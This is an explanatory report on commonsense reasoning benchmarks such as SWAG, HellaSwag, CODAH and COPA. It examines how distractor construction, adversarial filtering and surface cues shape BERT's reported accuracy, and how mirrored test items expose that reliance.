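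BERT-Large did fairly well on questions about idioms, answering 71.4% correctly. In one of these, a man on a first date wants to break the ice. The right ending is that he makes a corny joke, and one of the wrong endings has him throwing the ice at the wall. The model did worst on arithmetic questions, such as counting how many animals a woman puts in her car when she has two dogs and a cat. It got 58.2% of these right, while people got 97.6%. Only 87 questions are of this type, and three quarters of the dataset fits none of the labelled types.

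#### Why there are two BERT scores

The paper has two versions. In the June 2019 workshop version, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-Large with the settings its developers had used for SWAG. It scored 49.6% when trained on CODAH alone and 64.5% when trained on SWAG first. In the revised version, the scores are 67.5% and 69.5%.

The difference comes from the training. With the original settings, accuracy varied widely between runs. The standard deviation was 5.2 points for CODAH alone and 13.6 points with a somewhat smaller training set. Chen and colleagues also trained BERT-Large on 2,241 SWAG questions, the number available for training on CODAH, and it scored 28.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Some of these runs had evidently failed, as fine-tuning on small datasets often does.

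For the revised version, Chen and colleagues tried 18 combinations of batch size, learning rate and number of epochs, and chose among them by performance on the training portion. They also restarted any run that ended below 30%. The standard deviations fell to 1.2 and 0.3 points. GPT's settings stayed the same, and it scored 62.4% on CODAH alone in the workshop version and 62.3% in the revision, so the questions had not become easier.

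The revised scores are therefore the ones to use, and 69.5% replaces 64.5%. The older figure reflects failed training runs as well as the difficulty of the questions. The restart rule is still flawed because it depended on accuracy on the test questions, but it could only remove runs near chance level, so it is unlikely to have raised the score above that of a normal successful run. For comparison with other benchmarks, 67.5% is fairer because the other models in the table had no extra training on SWAG.

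The correction also reversed one of the paper's findings. In the workshop version, CODAH looked no harder than an equally small sample of SWAG. With proper training, BERT-Large scored 84.2% on the full SWAG, 75.2% on the small sample and 67.5% on CODAH. The gap between full SWAG and CODAH is therefore 16.7 points, of which 9.0 come from having fewer training questions. The other 7.7 come from the questions themselves, which were harder because they were written to fool a model.

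### Other ways of making wrong answers plausible

When people invent wrong answers, their wording tends to contain clues, such as extra negations. To avoid this, Sap and colleagues made some of the distractors in Social IQa from right answers to a different question about the same scene. For a scene in which Alex spills food, they asked workers what Alex needed to do beforehand, then used the replies as distractors for the question of what Alex will want to do next. Such answers fit the scene and read like sincere responses. They were also much closer in emotional tone to the right answers than invented distractors were. Other distractors in the dataset were invented.

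BERT's errors on Social IQa are what this method would produce in a model that relies on association. It often chose something that happens at the wrong time or applies to the wrong person. For example, when asked how Alex feels after beating Aubrey at arm wrestling, BERT-Large picked an answer that suits Aubrey.

Workers wrote the wrong options in PIQA by altering their own correct solutions, and in about 60% of the questions the two options differ by only one or two words. Bisk and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT-Large on 5,000 of the questions and used it to turn the rest into vectors. They trained a set of simple classifiers on these vectors and removed the questions that were too easy for the classifiers. BERT-Large scored 66.8% on the remaining questions, while the smaller GPT scored 69.2%. BERT usually beat GPT on other tests, and Bisk and colleagues attributed its low score on PIQA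 to the filtering.

Some Cosmos QA questions have "None of the above" as the correct answer, which is awkward for BERT because it scores each option separately. Huang and colleagues made 2,369 such questions by removing the right answer. In 70% of the other questions, they replaced the distractor that BERT found easiest with "None of the above". They examined 100 errors of a slightly improved BERT model and found that 14 were on questions where "None of the above" was correct, which make up 8.7% of the development set. At that rate, the model got about half of these questions wrong, compared with 30% of the rest.

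Abductive NLI provides the clearest measurement of what filtering does. Bhagavatula and colleagues had workers write explanations and then turn them into implausible ones by changing up to five words. They collected several of each for every story and used an algorithm to keep one pair that a model found hard to tell apart. They did this once with BERT as the model and once with GPT:

| Version of the dataset | BERT-Large | GPT |
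|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | about 88% | about 80% |
| Filtered with GPT | 72.0% | 52.6% |
| Filtered with BERT (the published version) | 68.6% | 63.1% |

Both filters hurt both models. GPT lost about 17 points to the BERT filter and BERT lost 16 to the GPT filter, so most of the added difficulty is not specific to one model. The model used as the filter lost more, though, and GPT fell almost to chance level on the set it had filtered. A low score on a test filtered with BERT therefore includes a penalty that other models escape in part. (The paper's headline figure of 68.9% belongs to a variant that considers the beginning and end of the story separately. The ordinary BERT model got 68.6%, and the difference is smaller than the variation between runs.)

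Filtering does not remove every clue from the answers. BERT-Large still beats chance when it is trained and tested on the answers alone. It got 59.5% on abductive NLI, where chance is 50%, and 45.5% on Social IQa, where chance is 33.3%. On Cosmos QA it got 40.3% and on CODAH 52.2%, both with a chance level of 25%. It beat chance by the widest margin on CODAH, which rewarded its writers for avoiding such clues but used no filter. Chen and colleagues point out that some of this above-chance accuracy is legitimate, since anyone with common sense can reject an ending in which a man phones his mother to tell her that he doesn't have his phone, whatever came before.

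### How much of the spread comes from the distractors?

Differences in the distractors probably explain most of the variation in BERT's accuracy across these benchmarks. The best evidence comes from experiments that changed the distractors but kept the subject matter the same. Random distractors raised BERT's accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 36 points, and filtering lowered it on abductive NLI by about 20. For comparison, the highest and lowest scores in the table, on SWAG and HellaSwag, differ by 39 points.

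The order of the benchmarks fits this explanation. On the common scale, BERT scores lowest on HellaSwag, PIQA and abductive NLI, the three tests whose builders used BERT itself to filter whole questions or endings. It scores highest on SWAG, whose builders filtered with weaker models. The tests that rely mainly on people to write or choose the distractors fall in between. This pattern can't prove the explanation, because the nine datasets also differ in length, subject and number of training questions, and nobody has built all nine with the same kind of distractor to see what differences remain.

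Some of the spread comes from training set size, which changed accuracy by nine points on SWAG, and from how the questions were divided, which changed it by almost eight on CommonsenseQA. The plausibility of the distractors also affects how much of common sense a test measures. On abductive NLI, BERT-Large got 73.6% right when the wrong explanation clashed with the beginning of the story, and 62.5% when it made a coherent but less likely story. Telling the likely from the less likely is a large part of what people mean by common sense, so a test with easy distractors leaves out much of the ability.

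The scores are therefore a poor guide to which kinds of common sense BERT has. BERT scores 0.61 on Social IQa and 0.37 on PIQA, but Bisk and colleagues removed the PIQA questions that BERT's vectors made easy, while Social IQa's builders filtered their test questions only lightly. That difference would produce a gap in scores even if BERT knew as much about objects as about people. Bisk and colleagues do give a reason to expect BERT to understand people better, which is that people seldom write down physical facts such as that a toothpick is a bad tool for applying eyeshadow.

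## Why did BERT solve SWAG and then fail on HellaSwag?

SWAG and HellaSwag use the same kind of question but differ in how their wrong endings were made. SWAG's were generated by a small language model of an older type and selected using simple classifiers of writing style. HellaSwag's were generated by GPT and selected using BERT itself. BERT-Large scored 86.3% on SWAG and 47.3% on HellaSwag. Researchers disagree about how much of that drop reflects BERT's abilities and how much results from the way the endings were selected.

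### Where SWAG's endings came from

Zellers and colleagues started with pairs of consecutive video captions. About 51,000 pairs describe YouTube clips of activities such as gymnastics or playing the guitar, and about 62,000 describe scenes from films. A grammar-analysing program split the second caption after its subject. The first caption and that subject became the context, and the rest of the second caption became the right ending. This is why the piano question stops at "She".

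An LSTM language model then generated 1,023 different endings for each context. Because it was trained on books and video captions, its endings sounded like captions. They tended to use words that suited the topic but make little physical sense, as good distractors should.

To choose among the 1,023, Zellers and colleagues combined four small classifiers into one:

- a network that uses the lengths of the context and ending, and how well a language model predicts them
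- a network that averages the vectors of the words in the second sentence
- a network that detects short phrases of two to five words
- an LSTM that receives only the 100 most common words, with a part-of-speech label in place of every other word

SWAG filtered its wrong endings with four models, all designed to detect an ending's style rather than whether it makes sense. It deliberately did not try to filter out events that are unlikely in any situation, such as riding a horse using a hose.

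### Adversarial filtering, step by step

The procedure starts with nine of the machine-written endings for each context and improves the selection in rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. Split the contexts at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train the classifier on the training part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. For each context in the test part, find the easy wrong endings, meaning those that the classifier scores below the real one.
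4. Replace two of the easy endings with unused ones that score higher than the endings they replace.

Each round uses a new split and a newly trained classifier, and the rounds continue until accuracy stops falling. Because the split keeps changing, the finished questions should be hard for such a classifier no matter how someone later divides them into training and test sets.

This invented example shows one round, with three wrong endings instead of nine. The context is "A man cracks two eggs into a bowl. He". The probabilities come from the same softmax that BERT uses to compare endings.

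| Ending | Score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| whisks them with a fork (real) | 1.2 | 0.416 | 0.247 |
| is is a bowl of the man | −0.8 | 0.056 | removed |
| eggs the fork and smiles at bowl | 0.4 | 0.187 | removed |
| puts the bowl on his foot | 1.0 | 0.341 | 0.202 |
| pours the fork into a glass | 1.6 | not yet in use | 0.368 |
| folds the eggs and puts them in his pocket | 0.9 | not yet in use | 0.183 |

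At first, the classifier gives the real ending the highest score, so all three wrong endings count as easy. The program replaces two of them. The classifier now gives the highest score to pouring a fork into a glass, and its probability for the real ending is close to the 25% of a random guess. The new endings are as absurd as the old ones but in better English, so a person still finds the question easy, while a classifier that uses only style can no longer identify the real ending.

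Filtering lowered the classifier's accuracy on SWAG from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then saw the real ending beside five of the surviving machine-written ones and picked the best two. The real ending was among those two 73.7% of the time, and in those cases it became the right answer. Workers rated a third of the machine-written endings as likely, so the filter had kept some reasonable continuations. The procedure removed any machine-written ending that a worker had ranked best.

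The filter could remove only the cues that its four classifiers could detect. Zellers and colleagues warned in the SWAG paper that subtle artifacts probably remained, and one of their results suggested this too. An LSTM using word vectors from ELMo, a pretrained model released shortly before BERT, scored 42.9% when given only the endings, compared with 25% for guessing. The best system given the full question scored 59.2%, and BERT beat it by 27 points within months.

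### What BERT could do without the context

In the HellaSwag paper, Zellers and colleagues looked for the source of this success by removing information from SWAG. They left out the context, shuffled the words within each ending, or did both. They then fine-tuned BERT on the altered questions and tested it on questions altered in the same way. The last column below shows how much of BERT's lead over guessing remained.

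| What BERT received | Accuracy | Share of the lead over chance |
|---|---|---|
| Context and endings | 86.7% | 100% |
| Context and endings, with each ending's words shuffled | less than 10 points lower | more than 83% |
| Endings only | 74.8% | 81% |
| Endings only, with their words shuffled | 60.4% | 57% |

The bottom row is the strongest evidence against the idea that BERT solved SWAG with commonsense knowledge. Given only the possible endings, with their words shuffled, BERT still did slightly better than the best system in the SWAG paper had done with the complete question. Zellers and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly taught BERT to recognise the stylistic patterns that separate human from machine writing.

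Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) first critiqued a different test in *On the Evaluation of Common-Sense Reasoning in Natural Language Understanding*, then added SWAG in a September 2019 revision. Their BERT model scored 80.9% with the context and 70.0% without it. This 10.9-point drop is close to the 11.9-point drop in the HellaSwag paper, so the effect does not depend on one group's training runs. They also pointed out that SWAG's wrong endings differ from the right ones in structure and quality, which could explain high scores without common sense. They still credited BERT with some understanding.

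That concession is reasonable because a model trained on endings alone can only use the endings, whereas a model trained on full questions can also use the context. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) makes this point about language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. On SNLI, a RoBERTa model scored 70% with part of the input and 91% with all of it. The model with the full input was also generally more confident in the right answer, which suggests that it had learned to use the extra text.

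The same reasoning gives a minimum for SWAG. The endings-only model got 25.2% of the questions wrong. The full model's accuracy was 11.9 points higher, so it must have correctly answered at least 47% of the questions that the endings-only model got wrong. BERT therefore used the context on a fair number of questions, but we cannot tell from these figures how often it did so on the rest.

Endings-only accuracy also reflects some knowledge of the world, as well as style. The filter left in events that are implausible in any context, and rejecting a horse ride with a hose takes some knowledge of horses and hoses. Shuffling the words makes this harder but still possible, because "horse", "hose" and "rides" are an odd combination in any order. Zellers and colleagues did not report how well people do on the altered questions, and without that comparison nobody can tell how much of the 74.8% comes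 from style rather than knowledge.

The shuffling result is easier to interpret. BERT lost little accuracy when shuffling the words in each ending hid who did what to whom, so it must have relied largely on which words occurred together. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, got a similar result by altering the context. They fine-tuned BERT-Large on intact SWAG questions and changed only the test questions. When they removed function words such as "the" and "of" from the context, BERT kept more than 90% of its original accuracy. They conclude that most of the questions BERT already solves do not require a grasp of grammar. BERT may still be able to use grammar when a test requires it.

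### A better filter could not rescue SWAG

The LSTM that wrote SWAG's wrong endings was a bigger problem than the simple filter that selected them. Zellers and colleagues tested a stronger filter by rerunning the procedure on the YouTube captions with BERT-Large in place of the style classifiers. BERT's accuracy levelled off at about 75%, far above chance, when the LSTM wrote the endings, but fell below 30% when GPT wrote them. The LSTM's text differed so much from human captions that BERT could still pick out the real ending, whichever LSTM endings the filter selected.

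This experiment has the same ambiguity as the endings-only test. BERT had the context as well as the endings, and GPT writes more sensible text than the LSTM. So BERT may have rejected the LSTM's endings because they read like machine text, because they made no sense, or for both reasons.

Some of GPT's endings were also good answers. Zellers and colleagues found that people got only 60% right on questions of this kind from the video captions, before any human checks, while BERT got 25.5%. An accuracy below 30% on such questions partly reflects bad questions, which HellaSwag needed a further stage to remove.

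### How HellaSwag differs

For HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues kept the captions from YouTube videos, dropped those from films and added passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. GPT generated the wrong endings after further training on each kind of text. BERT-Large then filtered these endings, restarting from its pretrained parameters in every round.

How far filtering lowered BERT's accuracy depended on the length of the endings. On the WikiHow passages, BERT began at 70% to 90%, and filtering brought it down to about 35% with endings of one sentence, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three. Longer endings make it easier for a model to detect machine-written text and for people to see that it makes no sense. Zellers and colleagues settled on two sentences, which fell in what they call a "Goldilocks zone" where the questions were still easy for people but not for BERT.

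Crowd workers then checked the questions in several rounds. A worker saw the real ending and five machine-written ones, and new endings replaced those that the worker found realistic. Zellers and colleagues kept the 25,000 video contexts and 45,000 WikiHow contexts on which workers most reliably preferred the real ending. Human accuracy on the video questions rose from 60% to 94%. BERT's accuracy also rose during the checks, which confirms that some of its earlier errors had been reasonable choices.

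In one finished question, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. In the right ending, she gets the dog wet and it runs off again. In the wrong ones, she rinses the bucket with soap and blow-dries the dog's head, uses a hose to keep the dog from getting soapy, or climbs into a bathtub with the dog. Every option is about washing, so the topic does not reveal the answer.

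The table compares accuracy on SWAG, on HellaSwag, and on the parts of HellaSwag. "New" categories are activities or how-to topics absent from the training questions.

| | SWAG | HellaSwag | Familiar categories | New categories | Video captions | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText (words and short phrases) | 29.0% | 31.6% | 32.9% | 30.2% | 28.4% | 33.3% |
| ESIM+ELMo (best before GPT and BERT) | 59.2% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 32.3% | 36.6% | 31.5% |
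| GPT | 78.0% | 41.7% | 44.0% | 39.3% | 43.8% | 40.5% |
| BERT-Large | 86.3% | 47.3% | 49.7% | 45.0% | 51.7% | 45.0% |
| People | 88.0% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.7% | 94.0% | 96.5% |

The new subject matter explains only a small part of BERT's drop in accuracy. HellaSwag's video questions come from one of the two caption collections used to build SWAG, yet BERT-Large scored only 51.7% on them. The biggest change from SWAG was in the wrong endings.

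BERT also scored 4.7 points lower on new categories than on familiar ones. With about 5,000 questions in each group, that drop is too large to be chance. Zellers and colleagues take it as a sign that fine-tuning did not teach BERT to generalise to new activities. The drop is fairly modest, though. BERT was 24.7 points above chance on familiar categories and 20.0 on new ones, so it kept about four fifths of its lead over chance. It could have kept that lead by spotting GPT's writing, since that ability would be as useful for a new activity as for an old one.

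BERT's errors give some idea of what it relied on. One WikiHow passage explains how to make up an excuse for unfinished homework and recommends blaming technology. The correct ending says that most people, including teachers, have had technical problems. BERT-Large gave this ending a probability of 29.1% and gave 61.5% to one about flying at high speed on a plane and needing a traffic report. Zellers and colleagues note that the ending BERT preferred has more technology-related words, though it is incoherent.

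### Training on one test and taking the other

Zellers and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT-Large on each dataset and tested it on the other. After training on SWAG, it scored 34.6% on HellaSwag, about 12 points less than after training on HellaSwag itself. It scored 28% on the WikiHow questions alone, barely better than guessing. They take this as evidence that solving SWAG required almost no general commonsense reasoning.

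In the other direction, accuracy fell by about 15 points, but from a much higher level. A model trained on HellaSwag scored 69% on SWAG's film captions, a kind of text absent from its training questions. The wrong endings for those captions came from the LSTM, so the model had not simply memorised GPT's habits. It had learned either to recognise machine-written text more broadly or to judge whether an ending makes sense, but the experiment does not show which.

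The poor result on HellaSwag also has more than one possible cause. A model trained on SWAG had compared only short caption endings, while HellaSwag's WikiHow endings average 41 tokens and its video endings 13. It also faced distractors that BERT-Large had helped to select. Even a model that had learned much about everyday events from SWAG could do badly under those conditions. The transfer experiment therefore shows that what BERT learned from SWAG was narrow, but not that all of it was style.

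### Is BERT a "rapid surface learner"?

Zellers and colleagues infer that models like BERT lack robust commonsense reasoning and operate as "rapid surface learners" of a particular dataset. The obvious objection is that they built HellaSwag by searching for endings that fool BERT, so BERT was bound to do badly on it.

Their reply is that the other models found it hard too, and that BERT still came first. The comparison with SWAG supports them. BERT-Large kept 36% of its lead over chance on the new test, GPT kept 32% and ESIM+ELMo kept 24%. If the filter had exploited only peculiarities of BERT, BERT should have lost the largest share. (The one exception to the general fall is fastText, which did slightly better on HellaSwag than on SWAG. SWAG's filter contained classifiers much like it.)

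The reply is incomplete because none of these other models was stronger than BERT, and a wrong ending that misleads BERT will often mislead a weaker model too. GPT may also have been at a disadvantage because it had generated the wrong endings and was likely to assign high probability to its own phrasing.

Better evidence comes from Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered four existing test sets, including Cosmos QA and Social IQa, with each of 18 models, several of them much stronger than BERT. Stronger filters generally lowered every model's score, which agrees with Zellers and colleagues. But a model nearly always dropped several places in the ranking, and never rose, when the filter was built on the same pretrained model. Phang and colleagues advise against measuring a dataset's difficulty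 with the model that filtered it, which is how BERT-Large's 47.3% on HellaSwag was obtained.

Their work also shows that a low score after filtering can be a poor measure of a model's general ability. On MNLI, a language inference test with three choices, most of the models scored between 80% and 90%. After the test was filtered with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. Only the selection of test questions had changed, not the models or their training. HellaSwag is a fairer test in one respect, because BERT could train on questions that had gone through the same filter.

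The HellaSwag paper gives a rough measure of how much BERT-Large's score drops when BERT-Large also filters the questions. Zellers and colleagues built versions of the WikiHow questions with different filters and without human checks. BERT-Large scored 63% when the smaller BERT-Base had done the filtering, and about 41% when BERT-Large had done it. Part of this roughly 22-point gap arises because BERT-Large is a better filter in general, and part because the filter has the same weaknesses as the model being tested. Zellers and colleagues stress that 63% is still far from human accuracy, but it gives a very different picture of BERT than 41% does.

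The selection of endings can greatly exaggerate how often a model errs. Suppose a model wrongly prefers only 2% of machine-written endings to the real one. A pool of 1,023 endings would contain about 20 of these, more than enough to fill all nine places. The model would be right about 98% of the pool but could still fail nearly every question in the finished test. Real filtering is less extreme because it trains a new classifier in each round and so exploits only errors that recur. Still, HellaSwag shows only that BERT has systematic weaknesses, not how often they would matter in ordinary text.

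As on several other benchmarks, human checks also widened the gap between BERT and people by raising human accuracy. The checkers removed wrong endings that fooled people and kept those that fooled only BERT.

Zellers and colleagues could accept most of this, because their standard is strict. They count a task as solved only when nobody can build a new version of the dataset that is easy for people and hard for the best models, so a model with a 2% blind spot fails whatever its average accuracy. BERT clearly fell short of that standard. Its low score on HellaSwag adds little support to the stronger claim that it learned only surface patterns in SWAG. The best evidence for that claim is still the 60.4% that BERT scored on SWAG with shuffled endings and no context.

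### Cues that BERT's filter left behind

HellaSwag was meant to keep SWAG's task and remove its artifacts, but later work shows that many remained. Tamborrino and colleagues gave RoBERTa-Large, without fine-tuning, only the endings of HellaSwag questions and ranked them by how well the model could restore their hidden words. This method picked the right ending 50.8% of the time, more often than BERT-Large did with the context and full training. On SWAG it scored 60.6%. It scored close to chance on COPA and CommonsenseQA, where people wrote the options or took them from a knowledge graph.

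Tamborrino and colleagues suggest that pretraining on human writing leads the model to favour it over machine text. If so, the preference need not come from fine-tuning, although Zellers and colleagues had supposed that it did. Filtering with BERT had removed the differences BERT could detect but left others that a better-trained model of the same design could use.

*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis et al., 2025; figures from the 2026 version) describes some of these differences. The study used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's validation set. Gemini flagged grammar or spelling errors in the wrong options of 68.6% of the questions, but in only 24.1% of the right answers. In 85.1% of the questions, it labelled at least one wrong option as implausible regardless of context. For example, one option recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or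 vinyl" seats for a car.

The 85.1% figure is not very reliable. Two people labelled a sample of 100 questions by the same criterion and agreed on only 40% of them, which is less than chance would produce. Gemini agreed with one of them on 79% and with the other on 47%. The criterion also requires only one bad option out of three, and a question with one absurd option can still be difficult. The figures for grammar are more reliable, since the two people agreed on 73% of the questions about wrong options and 86% of those about right ones.

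Chizhov and colleagues then tested ten recent generative models, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters, with and without the context. On average, about 68% of the predictions stayed the same when the context was removed. They conclude that HellaSwag is a weak measure of common sense, though they grant that it still gives some useful information about a model's general capability.

A model that uses the context may still choose the same ending without it, since the right ending can be the best choice in both cases. The context still helped Qwen 2.5, one of the two largest models. When it ranked the endings by likelihood, it answered 84% of the questions correctly with the context and about 62% without it. Adding the context corrected a wrong answer on 24% of the questions and made a right answer wrong on 2%.

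The audit did not include BERT, so its results do not transfer directly. The cues that took Qwen to 62% without any context cannot have helped BERT-Large much, because BERT-Large reached only 47.3% even with the context. However, the audit suggests another possible explanation for BERT's errors on HellaSwag. If many of the wrong endings are garbled, a model that chooses them may be failing to recognize bad writing, rather than failing to know what happens when someone tries to wash a dog.

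## What happens when surface cues are removed?

HellaSwag replaced wrong endings to remove surface cues, but new endings also change how hard the questions are. Another method keeps the answer choices and changes the context so that the wrong answer becomes right. In 2019, two groups used such mirrored items to study BERT. Its accuracy fell to chance level on a test of arguments, but by only two points on COPA.

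### The argument task and the word "not"

An argument usually relies on an unstated assumption, called a warrant. For example, "It is raining, so you should take an umbrella" assumes that it is bad to get wet. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) introduced a test based on about 2,000 arguments from news comments. Each item gives a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants. The correct warrant makes the reason support the claim, while the other makes the same reason support the opposite claim.

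In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that all of them do. To choose between the two warrants, a person has to know that Google is a search engine and how redirection would limit people's choice.

Niven and Kao found BERT-Large's best score of 77.0% suspiciously high because only one system in an earlier competition on this task had exceeded 60%, and because the items do not supply the background knowledge needed to answer them. They looked at the items that BERT answered correctly in run after run and saw that it relied on certain words in the warrants, especially "not".

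They describe such a cue with two numbers. Take a word k and count the items in which it appears in one warrant but not in the other. If there are α_k such items among n, and the warrant containing k is right in r_k of them, then:

productivity = r_k / α_k

coverage = α_k / n

Coverage is how often the word applies, and productivity is how often the warrant with the word is correct in those cases. Across the whole dataset, "not" has a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%. A program that picks the warrant with "not", and guesses when the word doesn't apply, has an expected accuracy of coverage × productivity + (1 − coverage) × 50%. The last column shows the result for each part of the dataset.

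| Part of the dataset | Productivity of "not" | Coverage | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 65% | 66% | 59.9% |
| Development | 62% | 44% | 55.3% |
| Test | 52% | 77% | 51.5% |
| All | 61% | 64% | 57.0% |

The word "not" alone barely helps in choosing the right answer on the test items, so it cannot explain a score of 77%. Niven and Kao found other predictive words, including "is", "do" and "are", and pairs such as "will not", but they searched only for single words and pairs. BERT also relied on "not" less than two simpler models did, which Niven and Kao take as a sign that BERT had learned when to ignore the word and use subtler combinations.

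To find out how much such cues could achieve together, they trained BERT-Large with parts of each item missing:

| What BERT received | Mean | Median | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 67.1% | 71.2% | 77.0% |
| Warrants only | 65.6% | 67.5% | 71.2% |
| Reason and warrants | 60.0% | 57.4% | 75.0% |
| Claim and warrants | 53.2% | 50.3% | 73.2% |

In the last column, the warrants alone yield 71%, the reason adds four points and the claim adds two, for a total of 77%. From this, Niven and Kao conclude that cues account for all of BERT's performance and that it "has learned nothing about argument comprehension".

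BERT's high score with warrants alone is striking, but the gains from the other inputs can't simply be added to it, because the scores come from the best runs of separately trained models. Median accuracy falls by ten points when BERT receives the reason as well as the warrants, probably because some training runs failed. The four-point gain in the best runs need not come from cues, since a model that receives a reason and a warrant can also use their meaning.

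### Why mirrored items defeat a choices-only model

The stronger evidence comes from mirrored items. Since the alternative warrant supports the opposite claim, negating the claim makes that warrant the correct answer. In the mirrored version of the Google item, the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly. The reason and the two warrants stay the same, but the correct answer is now that all other search engines redirect to Google. Niven and Kao combined the original and mirrored items in one test set.

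Suppose a model's score s depends only on the warrant. If s(A) is higher than s(B), the model picks A for both the original item and the mirrored one. A is correct for only one of them, so the model gets exactly one item right in every pair, and its accuracy is exactly 50%. (If the scores are tied, the model guesses, and its expected accuracy is still 50%.) The same result holds for any cue in the choices, however subtle, so nobody has to identify the cue first.

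More generally, let b be the share of pairs in which a model gets both items right, and z the share in which it gets neither right. Then:

accuracy = 1/2 + (b − z)/2

BERT-Large's best run on the mirrored test scored 53.3%. Across runs, its mean was 50.4% and its median 50.5%. Even in the best run, the share of mirrored pairs with both answers right was only 6.6 points higher than the share with both wrong. BERT did not reliably change its answer in the right way when the claim changed.

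The result shows that BERT did not use the claim as the task requires, but it leaves open whether BERT used anything besides the wording of the warrants. Only the claim differs between the two items of a pair, so a model that compares each warrant with the reason but ignores whether the claim contains a negation also scores exactly 50%.

The training data also affect the result. According to the paper's text, Niven and Kao trained BERT on the original items, where the cues helped predict the answer, and tested it on items where they didn't. (The caption to the results describes the training set as mirrored too, which conflicts with the text.) In a footnote, they report that training on negated items leads to accuracy above chance. They attribute this to word patterns that hold across claims and warrants together, and leave the figures to a later paper. Without those figures, it is hard to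 say how much BERT could learn about arguments when the cues are useless.

### Training on mirrored COPA questions

*When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* addresses that question more directly, using COPA. COPA also has cues, though weaker ones. In the training questions, the word "a" has 21.2% coverage and 57.5% productivity. "The" has 38.8% productivity, which makes it a sign of a wrong answer. RoBERTa, trained on the two alternatives without the premise (COPA's name for the context), averaged 59.6% accuracy.

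The researchers used this choices-only model to divide the 500 test questions into 190 "Easy" ones, which it got right in all three of its runs, and 310 "Hard" ones. After ordinary training, BERT-Large scored 83.9% on the Easy questions and 71.9% on the Hard ones.

The 12-point gap suggests that BERT relied on cues, but cues may not explain all of it. The best earlier method, which measures how strongly words are associated in a large collection of text, also scored higher on Easy (75.3%) than on Hard (69.0%). It never trained on COPA's alternatives, so it could not have learned their cues.

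The paper describes the Hard questions as having no superficial cues, which is not quite right. An average of 59.6% on 500 questions means 298 right answers. The Easy questions account for 190 of these, which leaves 108 right answers on the 310 Hard questions, or 35%. This is below chance, so the cues RoBERTa had learned tended to point to the wrong alternative on the Hard questions. BERT could hardly have reached 71.9% on them without using the premise.

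Next, five people wrote a new premise for each training question to make its wrong choice right. In one original question, a woman hums to herself, and the choices are that she was in a good mood or that she was nervous. In the mirrored question, she trembles. The enlarged set, called Balanced COPA, has 1,000 training questions. The test questions did not change.

Learning cues does not lower the training loss on mirrored pairs. Suppose a cue raises one alternative's score by 1.5 and nothing else separates the two. The cross-entropy loss is 0.20 when that alternative is right and 1.70 when it is wrong, an average of 0.95 over the pair. If the scores were equal, the average loss would be 0.69. Training therefore pushes the cue's effect towards zero, and the model can lower its loss further only by using the premise.

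The table gives the mean of three runs for each model, including runs on a version of Balanced COPA cut to the size of the original training set.

| Model | Training questions | All | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | Original (500) | 76.5% | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| BERT-Large | Balanced (500) | 74.3% | 76.8% | 72.8% |
| BERT-Large | Balanced (1,000) | 74.5% | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa-Large | Original (500) | 87.7% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
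| RoBERTa-Large | Balanced (500) | 86.1% | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| RoBERTa-Large | Balanced (1,000) | 89.0% | 88.9% | 89.0% |

After training on the full balanced set, BERT no longer did better on the Easy questions than on the Hard ones. It lost about nine points on the Easy questions, which is the best evidence that it had been using cues. Its gain of 2.5 points on the Hard questions is no larger than the standard deviation between runs of the original model, so it may be due to chance. Overall, BERT still answered about three quarters of the questions correctly, even though the wording of the alternatives could not help it during training.

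RoBERTa scores higher than BERT but shows a similar pattern. According to the paper's abstract, RoBERTa does not appear to rely on superficial cues. After ordinary training, however, it scored six points higher on Easy questions than on Hard ones, and this gap disappeared after balanced training. Two years later, several of the same researchers repeated the comparison in *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons* (Kavumba, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2021) and reported that balanced training narrowed RoBERTa-Large's gap from 6.6 points to 1.9.

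The same researchers also got good results with far fewer mirrored questions. Their training method makes a few ordinary updates on original COPA questions, measures the error on a small batch from a separate balanced set, and uses that error to correct the parameters. Trained this way on 450 original questions and 100 balanced ones, RoBERTa-Large scored 92.6% on Easy and 89.7% on Hard. A model can therefore learn to rely less on cues without losing accuracy on the questions that contain them.

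The mirrored questions seem fair. Crowd workers answered 97 out of 100 correctly, and all 100 of the original ones, although they agreed with one another less often on the mirrored questions. Some of the new premises take careful reading. In one, "I received a package" becomes "I received someone's package", and the right answer changes from being curious to taking the package to the post office.

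### Why did the two experiments disagree?

The two studies disagree partly because they were designed differently. Niven and Kao trained BERT on items with cues and tested it on mirrored ones, which shows what it had come to rely on. The COPA researchers did the reverse, training BERT on mirrored items and testing it on ordinary ones, which shows what it can learn when the cues are useless. Neither paper reports results for the other's design.

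This can't be the whole explanation, because BERT's score on the Hard COPA questions shows that it used the premise even after ordinary training. A lack of training data isn't the reason either, since BERT had 1,210 training examples for the argument task and only 500 for COPA.

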